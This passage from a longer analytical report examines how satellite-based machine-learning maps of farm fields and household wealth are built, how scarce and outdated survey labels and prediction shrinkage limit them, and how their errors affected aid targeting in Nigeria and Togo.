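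The makers say they filter predictions because most users need a map without obvious false fields in forests, deserts and wetlands, and because most countries have no reference data to show which polygons are right. They designed the filter to be conservative, so it doesn't count predictions as reliable in landscapes unlike the training data. They also published the unfiltered polygons and the full range of confidence scores, and they advise people working in places like Arsi to examine both instead of relying on the default. They suggest a stricter threshold for uses that need high precision, such as estimating area for policy reports.

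That last suggestion is questionable, because a missed hectare distorts a total as much as a false one does, and a stricter threshold would filter out even more of Zambia's farmland. Where registries allowed a check, even the default filter helped little overall. F1 fell by about a point in Austria and Latvia and rose by half a point in Finland.

Whether to publish a doubtful polygon depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the chance that the polygon is a real field, F the cost of showing a false one and M the cost of missing a real one, publishing is better when

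p > F / (F + M)

No single default cutoff can suit both a relief agency planning farm visits and a ministry that fines people for undeclared crops. For the agency, missing a farm might be nine times as harmful as a wasted trip, so it should include any polygon with more than a 10% chance of being a farm. The ministry would need a 90% cutoff if a false field were nine times as harmful as a missed one. Publishing every polygon would expose farmers to mistaken fines, while a filter strict enough for the ministry would hide many of the farms the agency is trying to reach.

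The default still matters, because many users will never change it. NASA Harvest's *A Global Map of Fields for Real-World Use* presents the accompanying tools as a way to serve organisations that can't build their own. Those organisations may also be the least able to judge billions of unfiltered polygons. If one of them counted farms in Arsi from the default map, it would get zero, the same as for an empty part of the Sahara. The confidence score doesn't separate the two cases either, because it is low both where there are no fields and where the model's output only resembles its false detections.

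The makers could mark such areas as "not assessed" instead of leaving them blank. They already publish how many cropland maps show crops in each cell, so a user can look for low-confidence cells that several of those maps mark as farmland. This would miss farms that the older maps also miss, which is a serious weakness in much of Africa. A direct check would be better. If trained annotators examined 200 randomly chosen polygons in Arsi, they could estimate the share that are real fields to within about seven percentage points, enough to tell whether removing all of them was a mistake.

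## Which places have labelled data, and what more would achieve

Checking the Arsi polygons would require local labels. Whether a country has them usually depends on decisions unrelated to machine learning. Governments record crops to pay subsidies or forecast harvests, and developers use whatever records result.

### Where labels come from

The European Union pays farm subsidies by area, so farmers declare the outline and crop of each parcel. Few other places have similar records. For *On the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Crop Type Mapping*, Chang, Stewart and colleagues (2024) looked for the best available crop labels on five continents and cut them into square patches up to 2.56 km across.

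| Region | Patches | Who or what assigned the labels | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 770,954 | Classifier using satellite images | 84% |
| Northeast China | 402,000 | Classifier using satellite images | 87% |
| South America (soybeans only) | 326,535 | Classifier using satellite images | 96% |
| Europe | 259,191 | Farmers | Not given |
| South Africa | 5,516 | Surveyors in aircraft and vehicles | Not given |
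| Northern India | 1,217 | Surveyors on the ground | Not given |

An older model produced the labels for about 85% of the patches, so a network trained on them also learns that model's mistakes. The South African and Indian surveys, where people visited the fields, supply 0.4% of the patches.

Annotators can also label satellite images from a desk, as they did for the African cropland comparison. This costs less than visiting the sites and works well for finding fields or trees, but poorly for telling maize from sorghum. Annotators can't judge wealth from an image with any certainty either, so wealth labels come from household surveys.

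### What Fields of The World contains

The main public training set for field outlines has 1,627,378 polygons from 24 countries. Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) assembled it by searching government databases and published research for accurate outlines licensed for reuse. Seventeen of the countries are in Europe. The others are Brazil, Cambodia, India, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Vietnam.

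In Brazil, India, Kenya and Rwanda, the labels cover only some of the fields in each image, so a developer can measure recall there but not precision. Cambodia, South Africa and Vietnam are therefore the only countries outside Europe where the dataset allows both measurements.

About 52% of the polygons are in the mild, rainy climate zone typical of western Europe. Equatorial rainforest has 100 polygons and hot desert has 596. The imbalance would have been worse if the makers had used the large European registries in full instead of taking two to four sample areas from each. They also removed orchards, vineyards, pasture and fallow land, so the dataset has no coffee or cocoa plots.

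Partial labels cause trouble in training too. If developers treat unlabelled land as background, the loss function penalises the model for finding real fields there. Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues left those pixels out of the loss, which raised the share of fields found from 8% to 10% in Kenya and from 26% to 30% in Rwanda. (The main text of their paper reports a much larger gain in Slovenia, from 7% to 20%, but the full results in its supplement put the starting figure at 19%.)

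Many more field outlines exist than developers can use. Developers rejected a Zambian dataset because its polygons were sparse and didn't match the images, and a Romanian one because nobody had recorded the year. Kern County in California has published crop boundaries since 1997, but without a licence that permits reuse. The US Department of Agriculture holds outlines for much of the country, but the 2008 Farm Bill generally forbids it to release them.

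Elsewhere, governments may have no registry to release. Chang and colleagues attribute the shortage of good crop maps to weaker rules on reporting crops, smaller government budgets and the difficulty of mapping small farms. Governments that don't pay subsidies by the hectare also have less reason to maintain such a registry.

### The household surveys after 2025

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), the source of the wealth labels in PovertyMap, lost their main funder in early 2025. The programme began in 1984 and has covered more than 90 countries. It surveys each country about every five years, interviewing 5,000 to 30,000 households each time. The questions are mostly about births and health, but interviewers also record the possessions and housing used to calculate the wealth index.

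The US government cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the American company that runs the Demographic and Health Surveys, four years early. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* counted 23 countries with surveys in preparation or under way. In ten of them, including Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, interviewers had collected the data but the analysis was unfinished.

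The programme has survived on a smaller scale. The Gates Foundation is providing $39 million until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies has added $4 million, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee. Together, these grants come to about $15 million a year, less than a third of the $47 million a year that the United States had been paying. Host countries and donors such as the Global Fund, the World Bank and UNICEF also pay for individual surveys.

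By May 2026, the programme had released six datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). But some countries have delayed their surveys for lack of money, according to Jerving's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (2026). Others have stopped contacting ICF, perhaps unaware that the programme still exists. *Navigating Uncertainty* reports that the cuts disrupted Nepal's preparations for its 2027 survey. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027.

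National surveys are also under pressure. In one assessment, 45 of the 68 statistical offices that replied had lost funding since January 2025 (Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, 2025). Nearly half of the offices contacted didn't reply, so the true share could be higher or lower.

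Many countries' data were old before the cuts. Fewer than half of all countries have household survey data from 2020 or later, according to *Global Poverty Beyond the Official Line* (2026). The latest available poverty surveys, which are separate from the DHS, date from 2018 in Pakistan, 2009 in Sudan and 1993 in Eritrea. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) had to use a 2007 survey for Timor-Leste.

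Old labels can produce a map that looks current. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) describes a map of African wealth in 2025, made from images taken between 2024 and 2026. Its newest labels were from 2014 for Chad, 2013 for Namibia and 2012 for Comoros, though these countries may have had later surveys. If metal roofs indicated wealth in 2013 but have since become ordinary, the map will overstate wealth, and nothing on it will show the error.

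Osborne (2026), in *Estimates that cannot fail visibly*, makes a similar complaint about child mortality estimates. In the UN's 2025 estimates, 38 countries had data for 2024 and 162 depended on extrapolation, yet the headline figures for both groups look alike. Osborne wants publishers to print the year of the latest source beside each estimate, which would be just as easy on a wealth map.

### Widening the training area

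If a country has no labels, developers can add labels from more countries and hope that some of them resemble it. *RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that turn a coarse rainfall map, with cells about 25 km wide, into one with cells of about 10 km. The researchers trained the models on one region (western North America), then on 3, 6 and 12 regions, and tested them on six others. For comparison, they also trained a model on each test region.

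The table gives errors in millimetres of rain per hour for two kinds of generative network, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN). The errors are continuous ranked probability scores, which compare a range of predictions with the actual rainfall. Lower scores are better, and the score for a single prediction equals its absolute error.

| Test region | Diffusion, 1 region | Diffusion, 12 regions | Diffusion, trained on target | GAN, 1 region | GAN, 12 regions | GAN, trained on target |
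|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.077 |
| Amazon Basin | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.179 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| West Africa | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| Horn of Africa | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Tibetan Plateau | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Melanesia | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.275 | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.272 |

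Adding eleven more regions to the training data clearly helped in West Africa and Melanesia but made almost no difference in the Horn of Africa. Even with all twelve, the diffusion model did worse in five of the six target regions than one trained on the target itself, by 17% on the Tibetan Plateau. The GAN was an exception at Cape Horn and in the Amazon, where it did better when trained on the twelve regions than on the target. Harder and colleagues didn't train a model on the twelve regions and the target together, which an agency with some local data would probably do.

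Quantile mapping, a correction that needs no labels from the target region, sometimes reduced error as much as training on the extra regions did. It replaces each input value with the value of the same rank in the training region, so that the wettest tenth of hours in West Africa, for example, has the same input values as the wettest tenth in North America. With the diffusion model trained on one region, it cut the error in West Africa from 0.084 to 0.077, the same as training on twelve regions, and on the Tibetan Plateau from 0.028 to 0.024. But it raised the error in Melanesia from 0.295 to 0.310.

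Field outlines show a pattern similar to the one for rain. Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues trained models on increasingly broad sets of countries, tested them in Asia, and then trained them further on local labels. The table shows the share of fields the models found.

| Countries in training | India, no local labels | India, with local labels | Cambodia and Vietnam, no local labels | Cambodia and Vietnam, with local labels |
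|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (for India) or the Netherlands | 3% | 13% | 0% | 18% |
| Seven European countries | 5% | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| All of Fields of The World except the tested countries | 14% | 19% | 16% | 24% |

Without local labels, adding six more European countries to the training data improved results by only two to four points, while using the full dataset added another nine to twelve. The full dataset included both smallholder fields and ten more European countries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of smallholder fields from that of having more data. Adding local labels removed much of the difference between the models.

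Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues write that their broadest model, which had no local labels, did about as well as the narrower models that had them, or better. That is a fair description of the results for India, but it overstates the model's performance in Cambodia and Vietnam, where it found 16% of fields and the others found 18% and 22%. Even the best model missed three quarters of the fields, which suggests that a lack of labels isn't the only limit on performance at 10-metre resolution.

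It is harder to tell how much the geography of *unlabelled* pretraining images matters. The comparison of Prithvi with its predecessor doesn't show this, because the two models also differ in size. Chang and colleagues compared two encoders pretrained on widely distributed satellite images with one pretrained on ordinary photographs. One of the satellite encoders, SSL4EO-S12, was 3 to 9 points more accurate than the photograph encoder in every region. The other, SatlasPretrain, was less accurate than the photograph encoder in five of the six regions, so worldwide coverage doesn't guarantee a better model. SSL4EO-S12 also gained about as much in the United States (8.6 points) as in India (8.0), so its advantage probably comes more from learning Sentinel-2's spectral bands than from training on images of unfamiliar places.

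### How many local labels, and where to collect them

Fifty local fields per crop were enough to train a model that beat one transferred between the United States and India. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of more local data by training crop-mapping models on 10, 100 or 900 local patches, with and without patches from the five other regions. The table averages their accuracy figures for the regions outside India.

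| Local patches | Five regions, local only | Five regions, local and foreign | India, local only | India, local and foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65% | – | 50% |
| 10 | 69% | 71% | 29% | 47% |
| 100 | 78% | 78% | 40% | 42% |
| 900 | 85% | 84% | 52% | 29% |

Outside India, training on ten local patches worked better on average than training on thousands of foreign ones, and with 100 local patches the foreign data no longer made a difference. However, these patches are large, and ten can contain thousands of small fields.

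The benefit of adding patches also shrinks quickly. Going from 10 patches to 100 cut the error rate from 31% to 22%, and going to 900 cut it to 15%. If this pattern continued, halving the error would take roughly a hundred times as many patches. Corley, Kerner and colleagues found a similar pattern in Iowa, where a classifier trained on a tenth of the labelled fields came within 5% of the F1 score it reached with all of them. Their task was easy, though, because it involved only four classes in one small area.

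In India, accuracy fell as the researchers added local patches to the foreign data, which suggests a fault in the experiment. The cause may be the timing of the images, because more labels can't compensate for images taken when the crop isn't in the field. The Indian images date from June to August, outside northern India's wheat season, and the South American images are from July, after most of the soybean harvest.

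The cost of a label depends on how far someone has to travel to collect it. The cancelled DHS contract was meant to support roughly 60 surveys, at about $4 million each. The African wealth study had an average of 483 locations per survey, so a wealth label for one location would cost about $8,000. This is a rough estimate, because the contract also paid for the archive and technical advice, other funders shared the cost, and each survey answers hundreds of questions besides wealth.

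Because travel is expensive, survey teams are tempted to label many fields in each village they reach. Survey statisticians have a formula for the best number per village when the aim is to estimate an average, such as a map's accuracy:

fields per village = √[(cost of reaching a village / cost of labelling a field) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between fields in the same village. If reaching a village costs $200, labelling a field costs $5 and ρ is 0.2, the formula gives about 13 fields per village. The table compares this with labelling 100 fields per village.

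| Fields per village | Villages | Fields labelled | Total cost | Equivalent number of independent fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 | $9,800 | 67 |
| 13 | 37 | 481 | $9,805 | 141 |

The second team collects about a third as many labels and learns twice as much.

The formula doesn't apply directly to training, but evidence suggests that location matters there too. On PovertyMap, rural estimates improved when Koh and colleagues drew the same number of training images from all the countries. In the French overseas territories, too many mainland labels made one crop classifier worse. A ministry with money for a few hundred labels should therefore spend it on landscapes and seasons missing from the existing data. It should also keep some randomly chosen locations for testing, because accuracy measured on deliberately difficult places would misrepresent accuracy across the country.

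Osborne similarly proposes funding mortality surveys first where the evidence is oldest and the most children die. Under that rule, a country with no recent survey is funded before one that is only due for its next.

### Who controls the labels

Developers and the agencies that use their maps benefit most directly from labels. Farmers may later benefit from better forecasts or faster aid payments, but they face a risk immediately. Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues warn that published field boundaries can reveal, without people's knowledge, how they use their land, and that companies or governments could use the boundaries in ways that marginalise smallholders. For example, a land buyer could use a field map to find farmers without formal title.

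The case for releasing labels openly is still strong. Fields of The World exists because governments and researchers published their polygons, and outsiders can't check a map against labels they aren't allowed to see. Open data can also get a lot of use. *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (Short Fabic, 2026) reports that 5,677 people in 124 countries downloaded 452,228 datasets from the DHS archive in the first three months of 2026.

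The same archive shows why countries may want control of their data. They own the survey data, but ICF hosts it, and for months in 2025 nobody could get access to it for a new project. Some researchers shared copies without permission, which Abdel Ghany says may have undermined the rights of the people surveyed and of the national statistical agencies. ICF is now looking for organisations to host backup copies, though Abdel Ghany questions whether it has the legal right to arrange this. ICF is also making sure each country has its own copy, which seems the more important safeguard.

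PRB reports that DHS users did not put country ownership among their top priorities when researchers asked what they valued. This is unsurprising, since users gain from access and bear none of the risk. John Wilmoth of the UN Population Division suggested that ownership may matter more for keeping the surveys going. With less foreign money, governments will have to pay for more of the surveys and may be reluctant to fund data they don't control.

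The DHS shifts the coordinates it publishes to protect households, but this can't work for field boundaries, because moving a 50-metre field by even 100 metres puts its label on a neighbour's land. A national statistics office could instead keep the polygons private, run developers' models against them and publish the scores. This is only a partial substitute for releasing the data, because developers would get a fair test but no training data. But the arrangement would be easy to reverse, unlike an open release. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* releases its data under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse the data for any purpose with credit, and a government that released its farm registry on those terms couldn't take back the copies.

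## Poverty maps and who receives aid

Governments often give aid to whole villages or districts because they have no record of what each household earns. They need a poverty map to choose the poorest places, but surveys alone are too sparse to produce a detailed one. Nigeria's 2018 Demographic and Health Survey interviewed 40,427 households but reached only 13.8% of the country's 8,808 wards, its smallest administrative areas (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022, *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*). Satellite models can estimate wealth in the other wards, but poor people may receive no aid where the models overestimate it.

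### From a survey to a list of eligible areas

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, made maps for ten countries in a typical way. In most of the countries, the labels were survey wealth indexes based on household possessions, which the researchers averaged over each surveyed village or neighbourhood. They summarised the satellite images of each place as about 4,000 numbers and used ridge regression to predict wealth from them. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

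sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients

The second term makes the model less likely to fit accidental patterns in a small set of labels. The fitted model can then estimate wealth wherever there are images.

A programme needs estimates for administrative areas, not for squares of land. Smythe and Blumenstock used a Nigerian map with cells 2.4 km across and averaged the cells in each ward, weighting them by population:

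ward wealth = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + …)

Here w is a cell's estimated wealth and p is the number of people in the part of the cell inside the ward. Suppose a ward has a town of 9,000 people with a wealth of 0.5 and three villages, each with 1,000 people and a wealth of −1.5. The ward's average wealth is 0, which is also the national average, so the 3,000 poor villagers would miss out on aid even if every cell's estimate were perfect.

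The agency then either accepts wards in order, starting with the poorest, until the budget runs out, or accepts every ward below a fixed poverty line. An *exclusion error* is a failure to reach someone who qualifies, and an *inclusion error* is a payment to someone who doesn't.

### Why the poorest areas look less poor

A model trained to minimise squared error predicts roughly the average wealth of places that look alike in its images. Its predictions therefore vary less than true wealth does, a tendency called shrinkage.

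Let Y be an area's true wealth and Ŷ the prediction, both measured from the national average. If the model makes the best use of its inputs, its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, because otherwise a simple adjustment would make the errors smaller. The variance of Y is then the variance of Ŷ plus the variance of the errors, and R² is the variance of Ŷ divided by the variance of Y. A line fitted to the predictions against the true values has the slope

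Cov(Ŷ, Y) / Var(Y) = Cov(Ŷ, Ŷ + error) / Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y) = R²

If a model has an R² of 0.6, its average prediction for an area 2 standard deviations below the mean is only 1.2 standard deviations below it. In the PovertyMap test, the correlation for unfamiliar countries was 0.78, which means the R² could be at most about 0.6.

The rule fits real maps fairly well. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2026), models trained on African survey data had an R² between 0.74 and 0.76 and an average slope of 0.79. Shrinkage should be much stronger where images explain little. A satellite map of the UN's Human Development Index explains only 29% of the variation within Mexican provinces, according to DW's *Satellites add a new layer to global poverty data* (2026). By the same rule, a municipality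 2 standard deviations below its province's average would get a prediction only about 0.6 standard deviations below it.

Shrinkage by the same factor everywhere harms a programme that uses a fixed cut-off, but not one that takes the poorest fifth of areas, because the order of the areas doesn't change. The table assumes an R² of 0.6, bell-shaped distributions and a poverty line 1 standard deviation below the mean, which makes 16% of areas poor.

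| Selection rule | Areas selected | Poor areas missed | Selected areas that aren't poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction below the poverty line | 10% | 57% | 31% |
| Lowest 16% of predictions | 16% | 41% | 41% |
| Prediction divided by 0.6, then compared with the line | 22% | 29% | 49% |

Shrinkage does not affect the middle row, but the programme still misses 41% of the poor areas because the predictions also contain random error. Applying the line to the raw predictions raises the share missed to 57%. Dividing the predictions by the slope brings it below 41%, but only by selecting more areas than are poor.

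Shrinkage can change how areas rank when it is stronger in one region than in another. Suppose predictions keep 70% of an area's distance from the national average in the north but only 40% in the south, where images are less informative. A northern village 1.5 standard deviations below average is predicted to be 1.05 below, while a southern village 2 below is predicted to be 0.8 below. The southern village is poorer, but the northern one ranks ahead of it for aid.

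### Unequal accuracy in ten countries

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock compared how accurate their maps were across whole countries with how accurate they were within urban and rural areas. They also simulated programmes for the poorest 20% of places. The ranges in the table cover the ten countries.

| Places compared | Rank correlation with survey wealth | Share of the poorest 20% found |
|---|---|---|
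| Whole country | 0.71 to 0.83 | 54% to 71% |
| Urban areas only | 0.51 to 0.74 | 46% to 65% |
| Rural areas only | 0.40 to 0.82 | 38% to 73% |

In every country, the correlation within urban areas, rural areas or both was at least 0.09 lower than the national correlation. As in the PovertyMap test, much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside. An agency that runs a programme only in cities should therefore expect more mistakes than the national score suggests.

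The errors also shifted aid between urban and rural areas. In eight of the ten countries, the simulated national programme gave rural areas 1 to 5 percentage points less than a programme based on the survey data would have. Rural areas are poorer on average, so shrinkage towards the mean makes them look better off than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth is less closely tied to urbanisation in those two countries, and the researchers think the model missed poor urban areas because it had learned to associate buildings with wealth.

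Two simple corrections helped when the researchers knew which places were urban. One shifts all urban predictions by a constant and all rural ones by another, so that each group's average matches the training data. This often brought the allocation closer to the survey-based one, but it could make it worse where the main problem was missing the urban poor. The other correction, which sets a separate quota for each group, brought the allocation close to the right one in every country. Neither helped much when the researchers used satellite predictions to decide which places were urban, probably because those predictions contain nearly the same information as the wealth predictions.

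The researchers randomly assigned 75% of the places in each country to training and the rest to testing. They chose random splits because agencies often use such maps within a surveyed country. The results therefore measure unequal accuracy within surveyed countries, and an agency can't use them to predict how the errors would change in a country without a survey.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing transfer. It used phone records and satellite data to find the poorest quarter of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. The model found 87% of them with random splits and 83% when the researchers kept neighbouring divisions together. The researchers then held out one province at a time and ranked the divisions within it. The model found 94% of the poorest quarter in Western Province but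 only 46% in Northern Province. Choosing at random would find 25%. The study had no comparison model trained on Northern Province's own labels, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall there comes from leaving the province out.

Errors were also 10.8% larger in the third of divisions that differed most in wealth from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. Some divisions in the first group are poor places in prosperous areas, and a programme based on smooth regional patterns could easily miss them.

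All these scores use an index of possessions as the ground truth, although many programmes aim to help people who consume too little. In Sri Lanka, the 25 areas with the lowest asset index included only 17 of the 25 with the most consumption poverty, even without errors from a satellite model. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* describes a newer model that works across many countries and periods, but notes that public consumption data with locations are too scarce for a proper test.

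### The reply from Nigeria

A flawed map can still be better than what an agency would otherwise use. Smythe and Blumenstock tested this for the Nigerian government, which was planning emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. They simulated choosing wards with the satellite map and with the 2018 survey, using imputed wealth for wards without survey data. They then checked both sets of choices against a separate survey of 22,110 households.

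The table shows the results for a programme with about 7.3 million recipients, a tenth of the number of poor people in Nigeria.

| Outcome | Satellite map | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people reached | 6.75 million | 5.79 million |
| Poor people left out | 66.7 million | 67.7 million |
| Recipients who weren't poor | 0.60 million | 1.56 million |

The satellite map reduced inclusion errors by 61.7% and exclusion errors by 1.4%. Both reductions come from the same nearly one million payments, which went to poor people instead of others. The percentage for exclusion errors is much smaller because, even with perfect targeting, the budget would have left out about 66 million poor people.

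The map's advantage came from covering every ward. In a simulation limited to surveyed wards, 92.3% of survey-based payments reached the poor, almost the same as the map's 91.9% for the whole country. When the researchers simulated choosing whole states, where the survey has plenty of data, the survey did better than the map, at 79.5% against 68.2%.

The map was also almost as accurate in wards that the 2018 survey had not visited (a correlation of 0.76 with the separate survey) as in wards that it had (0.79), although it was less accurate in very remote areas. But the 2018 survey had supplied training labels from across Nigeria, so this result, like the ten-country results, is evidence about gaps within a surveyed country.

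The government used the map for a cash programme intended to reach a million people, with payments beginning in January 2021. The programme was for the urban poor, so the national comparison may overstate how well the map identified them. Choosing whole areas also causes problems that a better map can't fix. Female-headed households received less than their share even when the researchers chose wards using the same data they then used for scoring.

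### Correcting the shrinkage

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud tested two ways to undo shrinkage without new survey data. *Linear calibration* uses labelled places kept out of training to fit a line, Ŷ = kY + m, and then reverses it:

corrected prediction = (Ŷ − m) / k

If k is 0.6 and m is 0, a prediction of 1.2 below the mean becomes 2 below.

Their other method, *Tweedie's correction*, doesn't assume a straight line. It moves each prediction away from values where predictions are crowded together:

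corrected prediction = Ŷ − σ² × (slope of log p at Ŷ)

Here p is the density of the predictions, or how common each value is, and σ² is the variance of the model's errors. The correction lowers predictions below the most common value, where the density's slope is positive, and raises predictions above it. If the predictions follow a bell curve with variance γ², the correction multiplies their distance from the mean by 1 + σ²/γ². With an R² of 0.6, that is 1 + 0.4/0.6, or 1.67, the same factor as linear calibration gives when k is 0.6.

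In tests on African survey data, with wealth averaged over local districts, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a 0-to-100 wealth index. In districts with at least 100 surveyed places, the slope reached 0.99. An older method penalises the model during training for average errors within each fifth of the wealth distribution. It brought the slope for individual places to 0.99 but lowered R² from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70.

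The researchers designed these corrections for comparing groups, such as estimating how much richer villages became after an aid project. Shrinkage makes such gains look smaller than they are. The corrections are less useful for choosing which villages should receive aid. With an R² of 0.6, dividing by the slope raises the typical error for a single area from 0.63 to 0.82 standard deviations, because it enlarges the random errors too. Linear calibration also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a programme with a fixed quota would pick the same places as before.

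A single correction for a whole map cannot fix shrinkage that differs between regions, because it adjusts all places with the same prediction identically. Each region needs its own correction, estimated with labels from that region. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud warn that bias can remain or return when the relation between images and wealth differs from that in the original data, as it may in an unsurveyed country.

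### Surveying the doubtful places

Another approach is to act on a prediction only when it is certain enough. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on roughly 70,000 African neighbourhoods to predict a range for each one's wealth index. Its R² was 0.75, near the top of published results, but half of its 90% ranges were wider than 28.7 points on the index's 0–100 scale. A range that wide, centred on the average neighbourhood, runs from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

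With a poverty line of 20 points, using the model's best guess mislabelled 20% of poor neighbourhoods as not poor and 13% of the others as poor. The researchers' method, *conformalized thresholding*, limits each error separately. It uses labelled neighbourhoods known to be below the line to find how far to lower the bottom of their predicted ranges so that no more than 5% of the ranges lie entirely above the line. It adjusts the top of the range in the same way, using neighbourhoods above the line. Any neighbourhood whose adjusted range crosses the line is left undecided. Both error rates were 5%, and the method classified 69% of neighbourhoods.

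An extension called SAFE uses these answers to allocate aid. Neighbourhoods clearly below the line receive aid, those clearly above it do not, and surveyors visit the rest. Suppose a country has 1,000 neighbourhoods, 250 of them eligible, and a survey costs $100 per neighbourhood. With a budget of $100,000, paying every neighbourhood would give each $100, while surveying them all would use up the budget. If the model correctly rules out 650 neighbourhoods and approves 150, surveyors visit only the remaining 200 and find the other 100 eligible ones. That leaves $80,000, or $320 for each eligible neighbourhood.

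In simulations of 17 countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than the other practical methods at every exclusion limit from 0 to 30%. The size of this advantage depends on the budget, which the researchers set equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood. If the budget in the example were ten times larger, surveying every neighbourhood would leave $3,600 per eligible neighbourhood and the selective approach would leave $3,920, only 9% more.

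The researchers tested transfer by using a model trained only on other countries for each of the 17 countries. SAFE still needed a small local survey to set its limits. Like other conformal guarantees, its limit on exclusion errors depends on that survey representing the places where the programme operates, and it may not hold for every ethnic group or province. The researchers recommend paying for a small, recent survey in each new region.

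Other evidence favours combining satellite data with survey answers. Using data from Togo, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that setting payments from satellite data alone would cost 18% more than using survey answers, before counting the cost of the questionnaire. Adding satellite data to the survey answers would cut costs by 6%.

### Who was missed in Togo

In Togo, a satellite map made without Togolese labels helped decide who received aid. In 2020 the government launched Novissi, a programme that sent emergency payments to people's phones. It began with informal workers, mostly around the capital, then expanded to the rural poor with money from the charity GiveDirectly. Togo had no recent survey detailed enough to rank its 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and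 colleagues, 2022) reports that the research team used satellite estimates from a model trained on surveys in neighbouring countries. The government made the 100 poorest cantons eligible, and a second model scored applicants there by how they used their phones.

The canton estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption in a 2018–2019 Togolese survey. The survey included few households in many cantons, which would lower the correlation even if the map were good. Still, the map was a weak basis for choosing people within the 100 cantons. In a simulation there, giving aid to the poorest cantons first would have missed 67% of the poorest people, compared with 70% for a random draw, 61% for an older survey-based map of larger districts, and 53% for the phone scores.

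The 53% doesn't include poor people in the other 297 cantons, who couldn't qualify however poor they were. Nobody has published a count of those who missed out on aid because the satellite model misjudged their canton. The 53% also leaves out people who were never scored. The table gives estimates for each requirement.

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Having a voter card | 83% to 98% |
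| Having access to a phone and SIM card | 50% to 85% |
| Having used the SIM card in recent months | 72% to 97% |
| Trying to register | 35% to 46% |
| Completing the registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Getting a low enough phone score | 47% of the poorest |

If the requirements were independent, only about 4% to 13% of the poorest people in the chosen cantons would have met them all. The true share was probably higher, because the groups that failed each requirement overlap. For example, someone without a phone is also counted among those who didn't try to register. Women were especially disadvantaged, since 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. A better poverty model wouldn't have helped anyone who lacked a phone or a voter card.

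The phone model's accuracy also varied by region, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022). When the model and phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the poorest fell by 10% to 14%, nearly cancelling the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

In a randomised trial, Aiken (2023) found that the payments improved recipients' food security and mental health, so people who were left out missed these benefits. GiveDirectly estimates, however, that the collaboration enabled 4,000 to 8,000 more people to receive aid. The rural programme had 57,000 recipients in its first 100 cantons, according to the World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021).

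It is unclear whether people could appeal. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) describes a free telephone line for problems with registration or payment. After registering, applicants received a text message saying they would be contacted if they were eligible, so someone with too high a score might have heard nothing more. Without a clear refusal or a stated reason, they would have had little to dispute. Algama and colleagues recommend that programmes let people correct omissions and appeal, and that a low model score alone should never exclude a household. People in a canton left off the list would also need a way to challenge the satellite estimate, such as a quick survey of a few dozen households there.

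## Insurance payouts and deforestation checks

Insurers can use satellite-based models to decide whether a government receives a drought payout. From the end of December 2026, satellite-based forest maps will also help determine whose coffee and cocoa importers can sell in the European Union. Errors in the insurance models have already cost people money, while most of the losses that critics expect from the trade rule are still predictions.

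### Basis risk

Ordinary crop insurance pays after an assessor inspects the damage, but an inspection costs too much for a half-hectare plot. *Index insurance* bases payouts on a number that insurers can get without visiting the farm, such as rainfall or a modelled yield for the whole district. Payment can be quick, and farmers can't increase their payout by neglecting the crop. The drawback is *basis risk*, the risk that the payout won't match the policyholder's loss.

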